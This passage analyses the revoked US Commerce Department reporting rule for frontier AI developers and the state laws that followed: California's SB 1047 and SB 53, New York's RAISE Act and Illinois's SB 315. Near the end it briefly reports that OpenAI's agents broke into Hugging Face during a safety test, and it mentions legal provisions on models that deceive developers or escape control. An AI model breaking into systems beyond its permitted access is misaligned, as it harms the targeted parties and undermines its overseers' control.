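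The bureau sent its new survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon were reportedly among those the duty would affect (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2024). Three days after the survey went out, the White House announced that developers now had to share their safety test results and report large computing clusters (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). So a federal reporting duty existed for about a year, although the bureau later described the survey as a pilot (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

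The act keeps answers confidential, so the public doesn't know which companies replied or what they told the government. A later comment from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, offers some clues to the questions. SIIA wanted the bureau to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It also wanted questions that reflected the limited role of outside evaluators, who usually don't decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey had probably covered both subjects.

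### What the proposed rule would have required

The proposed rule would have made the survey a regular requirement. It kept the order's threshold for training runs but changed the definition of a cluster. The original definition is in Chaudhry (2024), *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the Future of Life Institute.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
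| **Training run** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Run using mainly biological sequence data** | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster's maximum speed** | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| **Cluster's network** | Over 100 gigabits per second, within one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, not limited to one data centre |

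These thresholds were high for 2024. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their usual peak of 989 trillion operations per second. A developer could reach the training threshold with far fewer chips, since 16,000 H100s running at half their peak would perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days. A developer might therefore have had to report a long training run even if its cluster was too small to report.

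The quarterly notices of plans for the next six months would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven straight quarters before it could stop filing. The rule would have covered US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else in the United States, but not a foreign company training a model abroad.

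The questions had to cover training plans, ownership of model weights, security and red-team results, but the draft in the Federal Register let the bureau ask about other topics. Bullock considered this an extremely broad power to gather information. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, someone who wilfully refuses to answer one of the bureau's surveys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might worry its executives.

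### Who wanted the rule changed, and who wanted it gone

Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI went further and asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to make sure that safe and reliable AI was available.

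Trade associations made similar requests. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA also preferred one or two reports a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). All three wanted protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records.

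The frequency of reports affects how much warning the government gets. Suppose a company decides in May to start a large run in August. With quarterly notices, the run would appear in the July notice. With notices only in April and October, the government would learn of it after it had begun. If companies reported once a year and each notice still covered only the next six months, the government would get no advance notice of runs starting in the other half of the year. The bureau could ask for 12 months of plans instead, but those plans would be less reliable.

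Several safety and policy groups supported the rule, and most wanted it stricter. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the rule's scope "thoughtfully limited" and pointed out two drafting problems. The preamble listed specific dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication, but the binding text on red-team results left them out. The binding text also mentioned measures to "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a better score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would mean a more dangerous model.

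The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous capabilities within a week and hand over their raw red-teaming data. It also proposed a national register of large collections of AI chips and a confidential channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* similarly argued for letting staff and outsiders report voluntarily, and for extra reports after sudden breakthroughs. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, supported the rule, and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, recommended ways to strengthen it.

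Outright opposition came mainly from people outside the AI industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule, arguing that it misused emergency powers and put proprietary information at risk. The foundation had already sued in January 2024 for records about Biden's use of those powers, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). A group of state attorneys general led by Utah's also warned the Commerce Secretary that the order could centralise control over AI, Fox News reported.

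### Whether computing power is the right trigger

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation agreed that the government should collect data on the AI industry but called computing power a poor measure of risk, because a large model may be harmless while a smaller, better-designed one may be dangerous. The center wanted the reporting requirement to depend on a model's performance instead. It noted that draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, already recommended assessing what a model could do.

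The centre is right that computing power is only weakly linked to risk, but its alternative of measuring performance wouldn't work for advance notice, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Performance measures are also easy to dispute. SIIA warned in its own comment that the popular benchmarks were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed computing power as an interim threshold that the government would keep revising. This position seems better because the rule would have used the threshold only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

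More seriously, the threshold misses some models. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the US threshold. DeepSeek also said it had used less capable chips, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*. The rule wouldn't have covered a company training in China anyway, but a US developer could use the same methods.

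### Loopholes in the counting rules

A small difference in how an operation is defined can greatly change a developer's count. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The draft rule, following industry convention, counted this as two operations. If a developer could count it as one, a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would be counted as 9 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold.

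The draft was less clear about models that developers train in stages. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later refinement, but didn't clearly say that companies must add up the operations from every stage. A company that used 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two stages could argue that neither run reached the threshold. CCIA also complained that the definition was unclear, but wanted the bureau to list activities that companies would not have to report.

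When one model generates training data for another, the first model isn't being trained, so its computing arguably wouldn't have counted under the US draft. The European Commission's guidelines count that computing if the data isn't public. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and generating the attempts can take much of the computing. The draft's broad definition probably covered this, but a company near the threshold would have had a good reason to argue otherwise.

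Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a powerful model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use more computation when the model answers questions. A rule could address much of the problem with the first three methods by making developers count the compute used to train the models they started from. But developers may not know this figure if another company trained the original model. The fourth method adds nothing to training compute, so changing how developers count training compute would not help.

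The cluster threshold was also ambiguous because the draft didn't say which number format to use when measuring a chip's speed. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the more common 16-bit one, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit or about half that at 8-bit. The draft did exclude sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise twice the normal speed. The revised network test no longer referred to a single data centre, which brought in clusters that span several sites, but it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which left out some clusters with slower connections.

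Both CCIA and SIIA asked the bureau to draw on counting principles from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies most likely to have to report. There is a good argument for this, because reports are hard to compare if every company counts differently, and developers understand the measurements best. But an industry that writes the counting method can affect who has to report without changing the threshold, and few people outside the industry would notice. The bureau could have started from the forum's work and invited independent experts to look for loopholes.

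### Whether computation after training makes thresholds obsolete

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024, the day after the proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register. The model worked through problems at length before answering, and did better with more time. Using more computation for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, has since become a major way to improve results.

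The computation a model uses to generate text can grow greatly without counting toward a training threshold. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 1,000 times as much computation, but its training compute stays the same.

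Ansari concludes that training thresholds still help identify models that may be highly capable, but can't govern what happens after training. In his example, an ability might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that uses a lot of inference. Even Erben and colleagues, in a detailed defence of the EU's threshold that he discusses, treat inference as an open problem.

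The thresholds would still identify the leading developers, whose training runs have kept growing, so calling them obsolete goes too far. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released four weeks after Trump revoked the order, at several times 10^26 operations. The thresholds are worse at identifying followers, who can use better methods and more inference to match what the leaders did a year or two earlier with less training compute. Any dangerous abilities these companies reproduce are still dangerous.

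The duty to report clusters would have filled part of this gap. It depended on how fast the hardware could train models, so a company that used a very large cluster only to run models would still have had to report it. The bureau could also have asked about inference in its follow-up questions.

### Trade secrets and security

Reports under the rule would have revealed what companies planned to train over the next six months, where they kept their chips, how they protected their models and what dangerous abilities they had found. This information would have been very valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services, but the draft required companies to send their notices to an ordinary email address.

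SIIA objected that email was unsafe, even with encrypted attachments, and pointed to recent thefts of data from the government. This was a reasonable worry, because Chinese hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account in 2023. Supporters of the rule agreed that it needed better security. METR recommended end-to-end encryption and strict limits on access, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing system.

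The bureau could have met much of this objection without weakening the duty to report. The law already barred it from publishing companies' answers unless the president decided that keeping them secret would harm national defence. It could also have collected less detail, as CCIA and SIIA wanted, though that would have made the reports less useful. Some of the supporters' proposals would have increased the risk of theft. The Future of Life Institute wanted the bureau to hold raw test data, and IAPS wanted it to share safety information with other organisations. Both proposals would have helped people spot dangers, but the first would have given thieves more to steal and the second would have given them more places to find it.

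Unlike the toxic chemicals register, the AI reports were secret, so they had no outside users to defend them when Trump revoked the order.

### Whether the emergency law allowed routine reports

Critics attacked the order's legal basis soon after Biden signed it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who had worked on AI legislation, told Politico (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024) that there was no national emergency on AI. At a U.S. House hearing, a member argued that Congress had wisely chosen not to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies.

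Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information to administer the act, which Mehra read as covering the supply of goods needed for national defence. Presidents had used it for weapons, minerals, energy and vaccines. In her view, Biden's order instead addressed possible future harms and social problems such as discrimination, which had no direct link to defence production. She also thought Trump had stretched the act in 2020 when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open.

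Bullock thought the order had a much stronger legal basis. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and it does not limit surveys to emergencies or require them to end. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001. The draft rule also gave mainly military reasons for collecting the information, which made it easier to defend than the order's wider aims.

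Bullock's reading seems closer to the text when applied to a survey of what US companies can build and whether the armed forces could rely on it. His case is weaker for permanent quarterly reports with open-ended questions, because the bureau had traditionally used the power to study an industry at one point in time. In June 2024 the Supreme Court also ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, which made the outcome less predictable. No court ruled on the question. Bullock thought that probably only a company that had to report could sue, and none seemed interested. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to settle the matter by authorising the reports explicitly.

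### The burden on small firms and open models

The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to file. All three trade associations said this estimate was much too low. The Chamber of Commerce said a company would need its engineers, safety testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast how much computing customers will want. SIIA was particularly worried about start-ups.

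The associations may well be right about the hours, but the cost would still be small for any company above the training threshold, including a start-up. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours on H100s working at half their peak speed, which would cost $112 million at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour. If the reports took ten times as long as the bureau expected and each hour cost $200, the company would spend about $670,000 a year on them, or 0.6% of the cost of one such run. The burden could spread to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but the order required the department to keep its thresholds up to date.

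The Center for Data Innovation raised a different problem for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. The rule required companies to report who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. Those questions can be hard to answer when contributors work informally in several countries. But the duty applied to whoever carried out the training run, which someone would have to fund at a cost of $112 million in computing. For a model with public weights, the bureau could have accepted a short statement that they were public. Informal contributors who later adapted the model would rarely have come near the threshold. The objection would be stronger if large groups of volunteers learned to train frontier models together on their own machines.

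### Free speech

The First Amendment can stop the government from forcing people or companies to speak. On 4 September 2024, five days before the bureau announced its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The state published those reports, and the court thought the requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

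The Commerce rule would have been easier to defend, because it dealt mostly with facts and kept the answers confidential. In 2011 another federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge from an investment adviser that didn't want to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court said that confidential reports to a regulator are like the many other disclosures a government needs to function. If companies could refuse such reports on free-speech grounds, they could refuse to file tax returns on the same grounds.

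Whether a model poses a serious national security risk is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the number of operations in a training run. A developer might therefore have had a better case against the rule's broader questions, especially if the government later published the answers. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce didn't make this argument in their comments, perhaps because they thought it weak or saw no need for it while they were asking only for changes.

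### What lobbying did and what the election did

Before he won the 2024 election, Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, as Mehra noted. The comment period on the rule ended on 11 October, 25 days before the vote. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, in a directive that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies on many subjects. Three days later he signed another order aimed at Biden's remaining AI policies (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*).

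The change of president therefore explains the end of the duty much better than the companies' comments do. The companies and their trade associations had asked for less frequent reports, narrower questions and better security, and they would probably have got some of this if the Democrats had kept the White House. Bullock, writing in October 2024, expected the bureau to adopt an amended version of the rule unless a new administration scrapped it.

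The comments may not show everything the companies wanted, however. Politico reported in January 2024 that industry advocates opposed the reporting requirement, yet by October the main trade associations were asking only for changes to it. The public comments don't show whether the associations had come to accept the requirement or thought that open opposition would achieve little with Biden's officials and be unnecessary if Trump won.

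Lobbying could also have mattered earlier, by making repeal a popular cause among Republicans. Conservative groups and officials had attacked the order for more than a year before Trump revoked it. The White House, as quoted by the Lexington Institute, explained that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". Some technology investors, including Marc Andreessen, had supported Trump partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI. Their support may have reinforced his position, but he had many other reasons to cancel Biden's orders.

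The Biden administration's choices made the duty easy to remove. The bureau took more than ten months after the order to propose a rule, which left little time to finish it. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because the bureau would normally have had to propose a repeal and invite comments, as the EPA has had to do with greenhouse gas reporting. A duty created by Congress would have been even harder to undo.

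### What has replaced it

No federal law or rule now requires companies to report their training compute or large clusters. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation instead of formal approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) called this approach more favourable to industry. The order also gives the government less warning, since under the Commerce rule companies would have reported training runs up to six months before they began.

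A later president could try to revive the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the power to collect information. Officials could start from the bureau's draft, the comments on it and the experience of the 2024 survey. But the new rule would need clearer instructions for counting training compute and a way to handle inference. It would also face the same legal objections, and a successor could revoke it just as quickly.

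## How lobbying changed state laws on frontier AI

The federal duty to report training runs lasted about a year, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a reporting law for frontier developers since September 2025. California enacted its law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

CSIS compared these bills and found that the strictest proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. Lobbying could explain that pattern, but so could legislators' and governors' own doubts about the stricter proposals. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare successive drafts with companies' written requests.

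### Five texts compared

The table starts with SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and SB 53, for which it uses the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act appears in two versions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the text that the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the amendment that replaced it in 2026. The last column covers SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it.

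| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed and signed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26, with a separate test for models distilled from larger ones | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| **Money threshold** | Training cost over $100 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million for most duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | As in California | As in California |
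| **Published** | Safety protocol, audit report | Safety framework, report with each new model | Safety protocol | Safety framework, report with each new model | Safety framework, report with each new model, audit report |
| **Filed with the state** | Safety protocol, yearly compliance statement | Summaries of risks from internal use | Safety protocol | Summaries of risks from internal use, owners and contacts | Summaries of risks from internal use, owners and contacts, audit report |
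| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Liability** | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; state can sue for damages | No new liability for harm | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; no private lawsuits | No ban; no private lawsuits | No ban; no private lawsuits |
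| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Start date** | 2025, with audits a year later | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| **Notice of a training run** | No | No | No | No | No |
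| **Compute figure** | No | No | No | No | No |

CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for incident reports in Illinois, but the Senate's text says 72 hours.

The switch from training cost to revenue changed which duties apply to which developers. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors, trained a very large model and sold nothing yet would have been fully subject to SB 1047. Under SB 53 it has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The cost test was also weak because computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million at $2 per chip-hour but $84 million at $1.50, which would have put it outside SB 1047.

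### Training runs and compute figures

None of these five texts requires a developer to tell the state that it plans a training run or how much compute it used. SB 1047 came closest, since a developer would have had to publish its safety protocol and send a copy to the attorney general before it started training a covered model. The state might then have inferred that a run was coming, but not its date or size.

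The first draft of the RAISE Act came closest to requiring a compute figure. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to give the attorney general an annual update on the total cost of the compute they had used to train frontier models. Officials could have roughly estimated operations from this total. At $2 per chip-hour, a rise of $560 million would suggest about 5 × 10^26 operations of new training. The draft also required companies to publish a safety protocol before training their first frontier model at this scale.

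Legislators removed both duties before they passed the bill in June, possibly because of industry pressure. But the drafts suggest a more mundane reason for dropping the cost figure. The first version set penalties as a percentage of the compute cost a company reported, and legislators no longer needed the figure for that purpose once they switched to fixed sums.

Without compute figures, outsiders can't easily tell which companies a law covers. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But Anthropic, which made none of the three, has also published a framework to comply with California's law. New York and Illinois will make this slightly easier by each publishing a list of the large developers that have filed the required statement of their owners and contacts.

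### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and its opponents included the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

The bill would have regulated operators of computing clusters as well as developers. It defined a cluster much as President Biden's order did. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the computing for, and assess whether they intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep these records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request, but not report them routinely. It would also have needed the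 ability to shut down the customer's models. None of the later laws has similar requirements.

An earlier version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and made developers certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. Its letter makes it possible to compare requests with results:

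| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Removed it, but kept a nine-member board to approve changes to the thresholds |
| Much less enforcement before any harm occurs | Allowed large fines only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Courts should consider the quality of a company's safety protocol | Listed this among the factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care |
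| No rules on the pricing of computing | Removed them |
| No customer checks by cluster operators | Kept them |

Wiener said at the time that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, so lobbying almost certainly caused some of these changes. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges. Start-up investors had warned that developers could go to prison, a claim Wiener called misleading.

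Legislators yielded only in part. They kept the cluster duties over Anthropic's objection. They also moved the start of audits up to 2026 in the final bill, from 2028 in amendments proposed in a California State Assembly analysis.

The changes partly won over Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company wasn't certain. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and Meta raised concerns. OpenAI opposed it outright, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk supported it, although it would probably have covered his company, xAI.

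### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the veto message, which CSIS quotes, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Critics outside the large AI companies had made related arguments against SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would harm academic research and open models. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in her start-up. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, especially its shutdown requirement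 and its duties on cluster operators.

These objections mean the veto can't be attributed to lobbying alone, but Newsom's stated reason doesn't fully explain it either. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and also leaves out smaller models. The bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers. That suggests the burden on developers, which was the companies' main complaint, worried him at least as much as the choice of models.

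### SB 53 and the companies' changing positions

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, third-party testing and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed much of this advice. It has no shutdown requirement, no duties for cluster operators and no ban on releasing risky models. A legislator could have preferred a lighter law like this without industry pressure, since detailed rules for AI may quickly become outdated.

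According to CSIS, legislators added a mandatory outside audit to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS sees the removal as a sign that such measures are fragile when industry opposes them. Newsom's experts had spoken well of third-party testing, so their report is an unlikely reason for the removal. Still, the link to lobbying is an inference from the timing and from general industry opposition, because the successive versions of the bill don't show whose request legislators accepted.

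The cause of two other provisions is also uncertain:

- **The revenue test.** In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would spare companies with revenue below roughly $100 million. SB 53 has a similar test, but sets the figure at $500 million. Legislators may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but the higher figure must have come from elsewhere.
- **Federal equivalents.** OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 offers something much narrower. The state's emergency office may accept federal rules on incident reports if they are at least as strict as California's.

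Some late changes made the bill stricter. The final text counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in an earlier version, CSIS found. It also covers models that escape their developer's control, which SB 1047's list of critical harms did not include.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, saying it would prefer a federal law but AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. It already published most of what the bill required, so it would have to change little while its rivals would also be bound, much as the stricter CFC rules helped DuPont. OpenAI opposed the bill, but after Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the clause on federal rules as a step toward harmonisation, and Meta called the law a step in the right direction.

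In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office said the law balanced public safety against growth in an important local industry and filled a gap left by the federal government. It also said that California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. A governor has good reason to worry about losing such companies even if none of them lobbies him.

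### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature changed the RAISE Act a great deal before passing it. Besides the compute figure, the first draft had an annual outside audit and whistleblower protections, neither of which was in the text that passed in June 2025. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit to months of negotiations, heavily influenced by industry, after the bill passed. But the passed version already had no audit. Industry pressure may still have been responsible, since CSIS reports fierce opposition to the audit, but it must have come before the bill passed.

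The bill as passed was still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its fines were ten times as high. Its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the bill to requiring seat belts and airbags in cars (Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*).

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one over SB 1047. Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, complained that it could endanger smaller companies by imposing multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The super PAC network Leading the Future had announced that it would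 campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace most of it. The 2026 amendment repeals the original article and copies long passages of SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident. It also gives the industry some of what it wanted by removing the ban on risky releases and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

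Hochul gave a different reason, saying that following California would create a common standard among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This is plausible, since companies would otherwise have had to work with two sets of definitions. Eight days earlier, President Trump had also ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and New York may have thought it safer to align its law with California's. The industry probably influenced the rewrite, but the evidence doesn't show that its lobbying was decisive.

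The amendment weakened only some of the requirements. It kept the 72-hour deadline rather than adopting California's 15 days. It added reports with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also created an office, funded by the large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules that require more reporting, so New York could in principle require training notices or compute figures later without a new statute. Companies that want to prevent this will have to lobby the office.

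In the rewrite, New York gave up its power to fine a company for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, but it will receive more information than the original act required. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law when Hochul signed it, while calling for a federal one.

### Illinois and the return of the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law uses the same template as the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, but adds the annual outside audit that both states had dropped.

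Not every Illinois proposal included the audit. The published summary of *SB3312*, an earlier bill with the same name, doesn't mention one. Representative Daniel Didech's separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included audits, and he attended the signing of SB 315.

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, tried to stop the audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Capitol News Illinois reported. The Senate passed the bill with the audit the next day. In the end, only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald.

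TechNet's concern about standards is valid and also applies to the White House accord. But the Illinois audit is narrower than an assessment of whether a model is safe. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's duties, including its own framework, and describe any material departures. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so some conflict of interest remains. Audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves time to develop standards.

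OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that also required audits. Its reasons can only be inferred, but it may have found SB 315 more acceptable because the bill has no ban on risky releases, its fines are much lower than those in SB 1047, and OpenAI already had to follow most of the same rules in California. An audit required of every large developer also burdens each of them less than an audit it adopts alone.

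The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have given developers much more. It would have protected them from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. They could also have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, the same two alternatives that OpenAI had proposed to Newsom. This similarity suggests that the proposals had a common origin, but doesn't prove it.

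Pritzker presented SB 315 as a way for Illinois to lead in setting "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves, which companies value. It requires outside audits, and a developer may follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois law only if that rule requires outside audits at least as strict.

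### The first year under SB 53

Only California's law has been in force long enough to provide any evidence of how it works, and most of that evidence is not public. Companies have published frameworks, but they send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency office in confidence. Nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported. The office must produce anonymised summaries of incidents each year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

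Very few incidents may be reportable under SB 53, because it defines them narrowly. SB 1047 covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting without a user's request. The original RAISE Act was similar. SB 53 mostly requires a death or injury, except in its clause on models that deceive their developers.

The narrower definition can exclude incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a safety test. The break-in could well have counted as an incident under SB 1047, with a report due within 72 hours. Under SB 53 it probably doesn't count unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that the test wasn't designed to provoke. The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law copy California's definition, so a faster deadline in those states won't get incidents of this kind reported. The drafts don't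 show who asked for the narrower wording. A state might reasonably want to avoid a flood of trivial reports, but it can also learn about a danger from near misses before anyone is hurt.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, which had graded companies on the Seoul commitments, made the best-known accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

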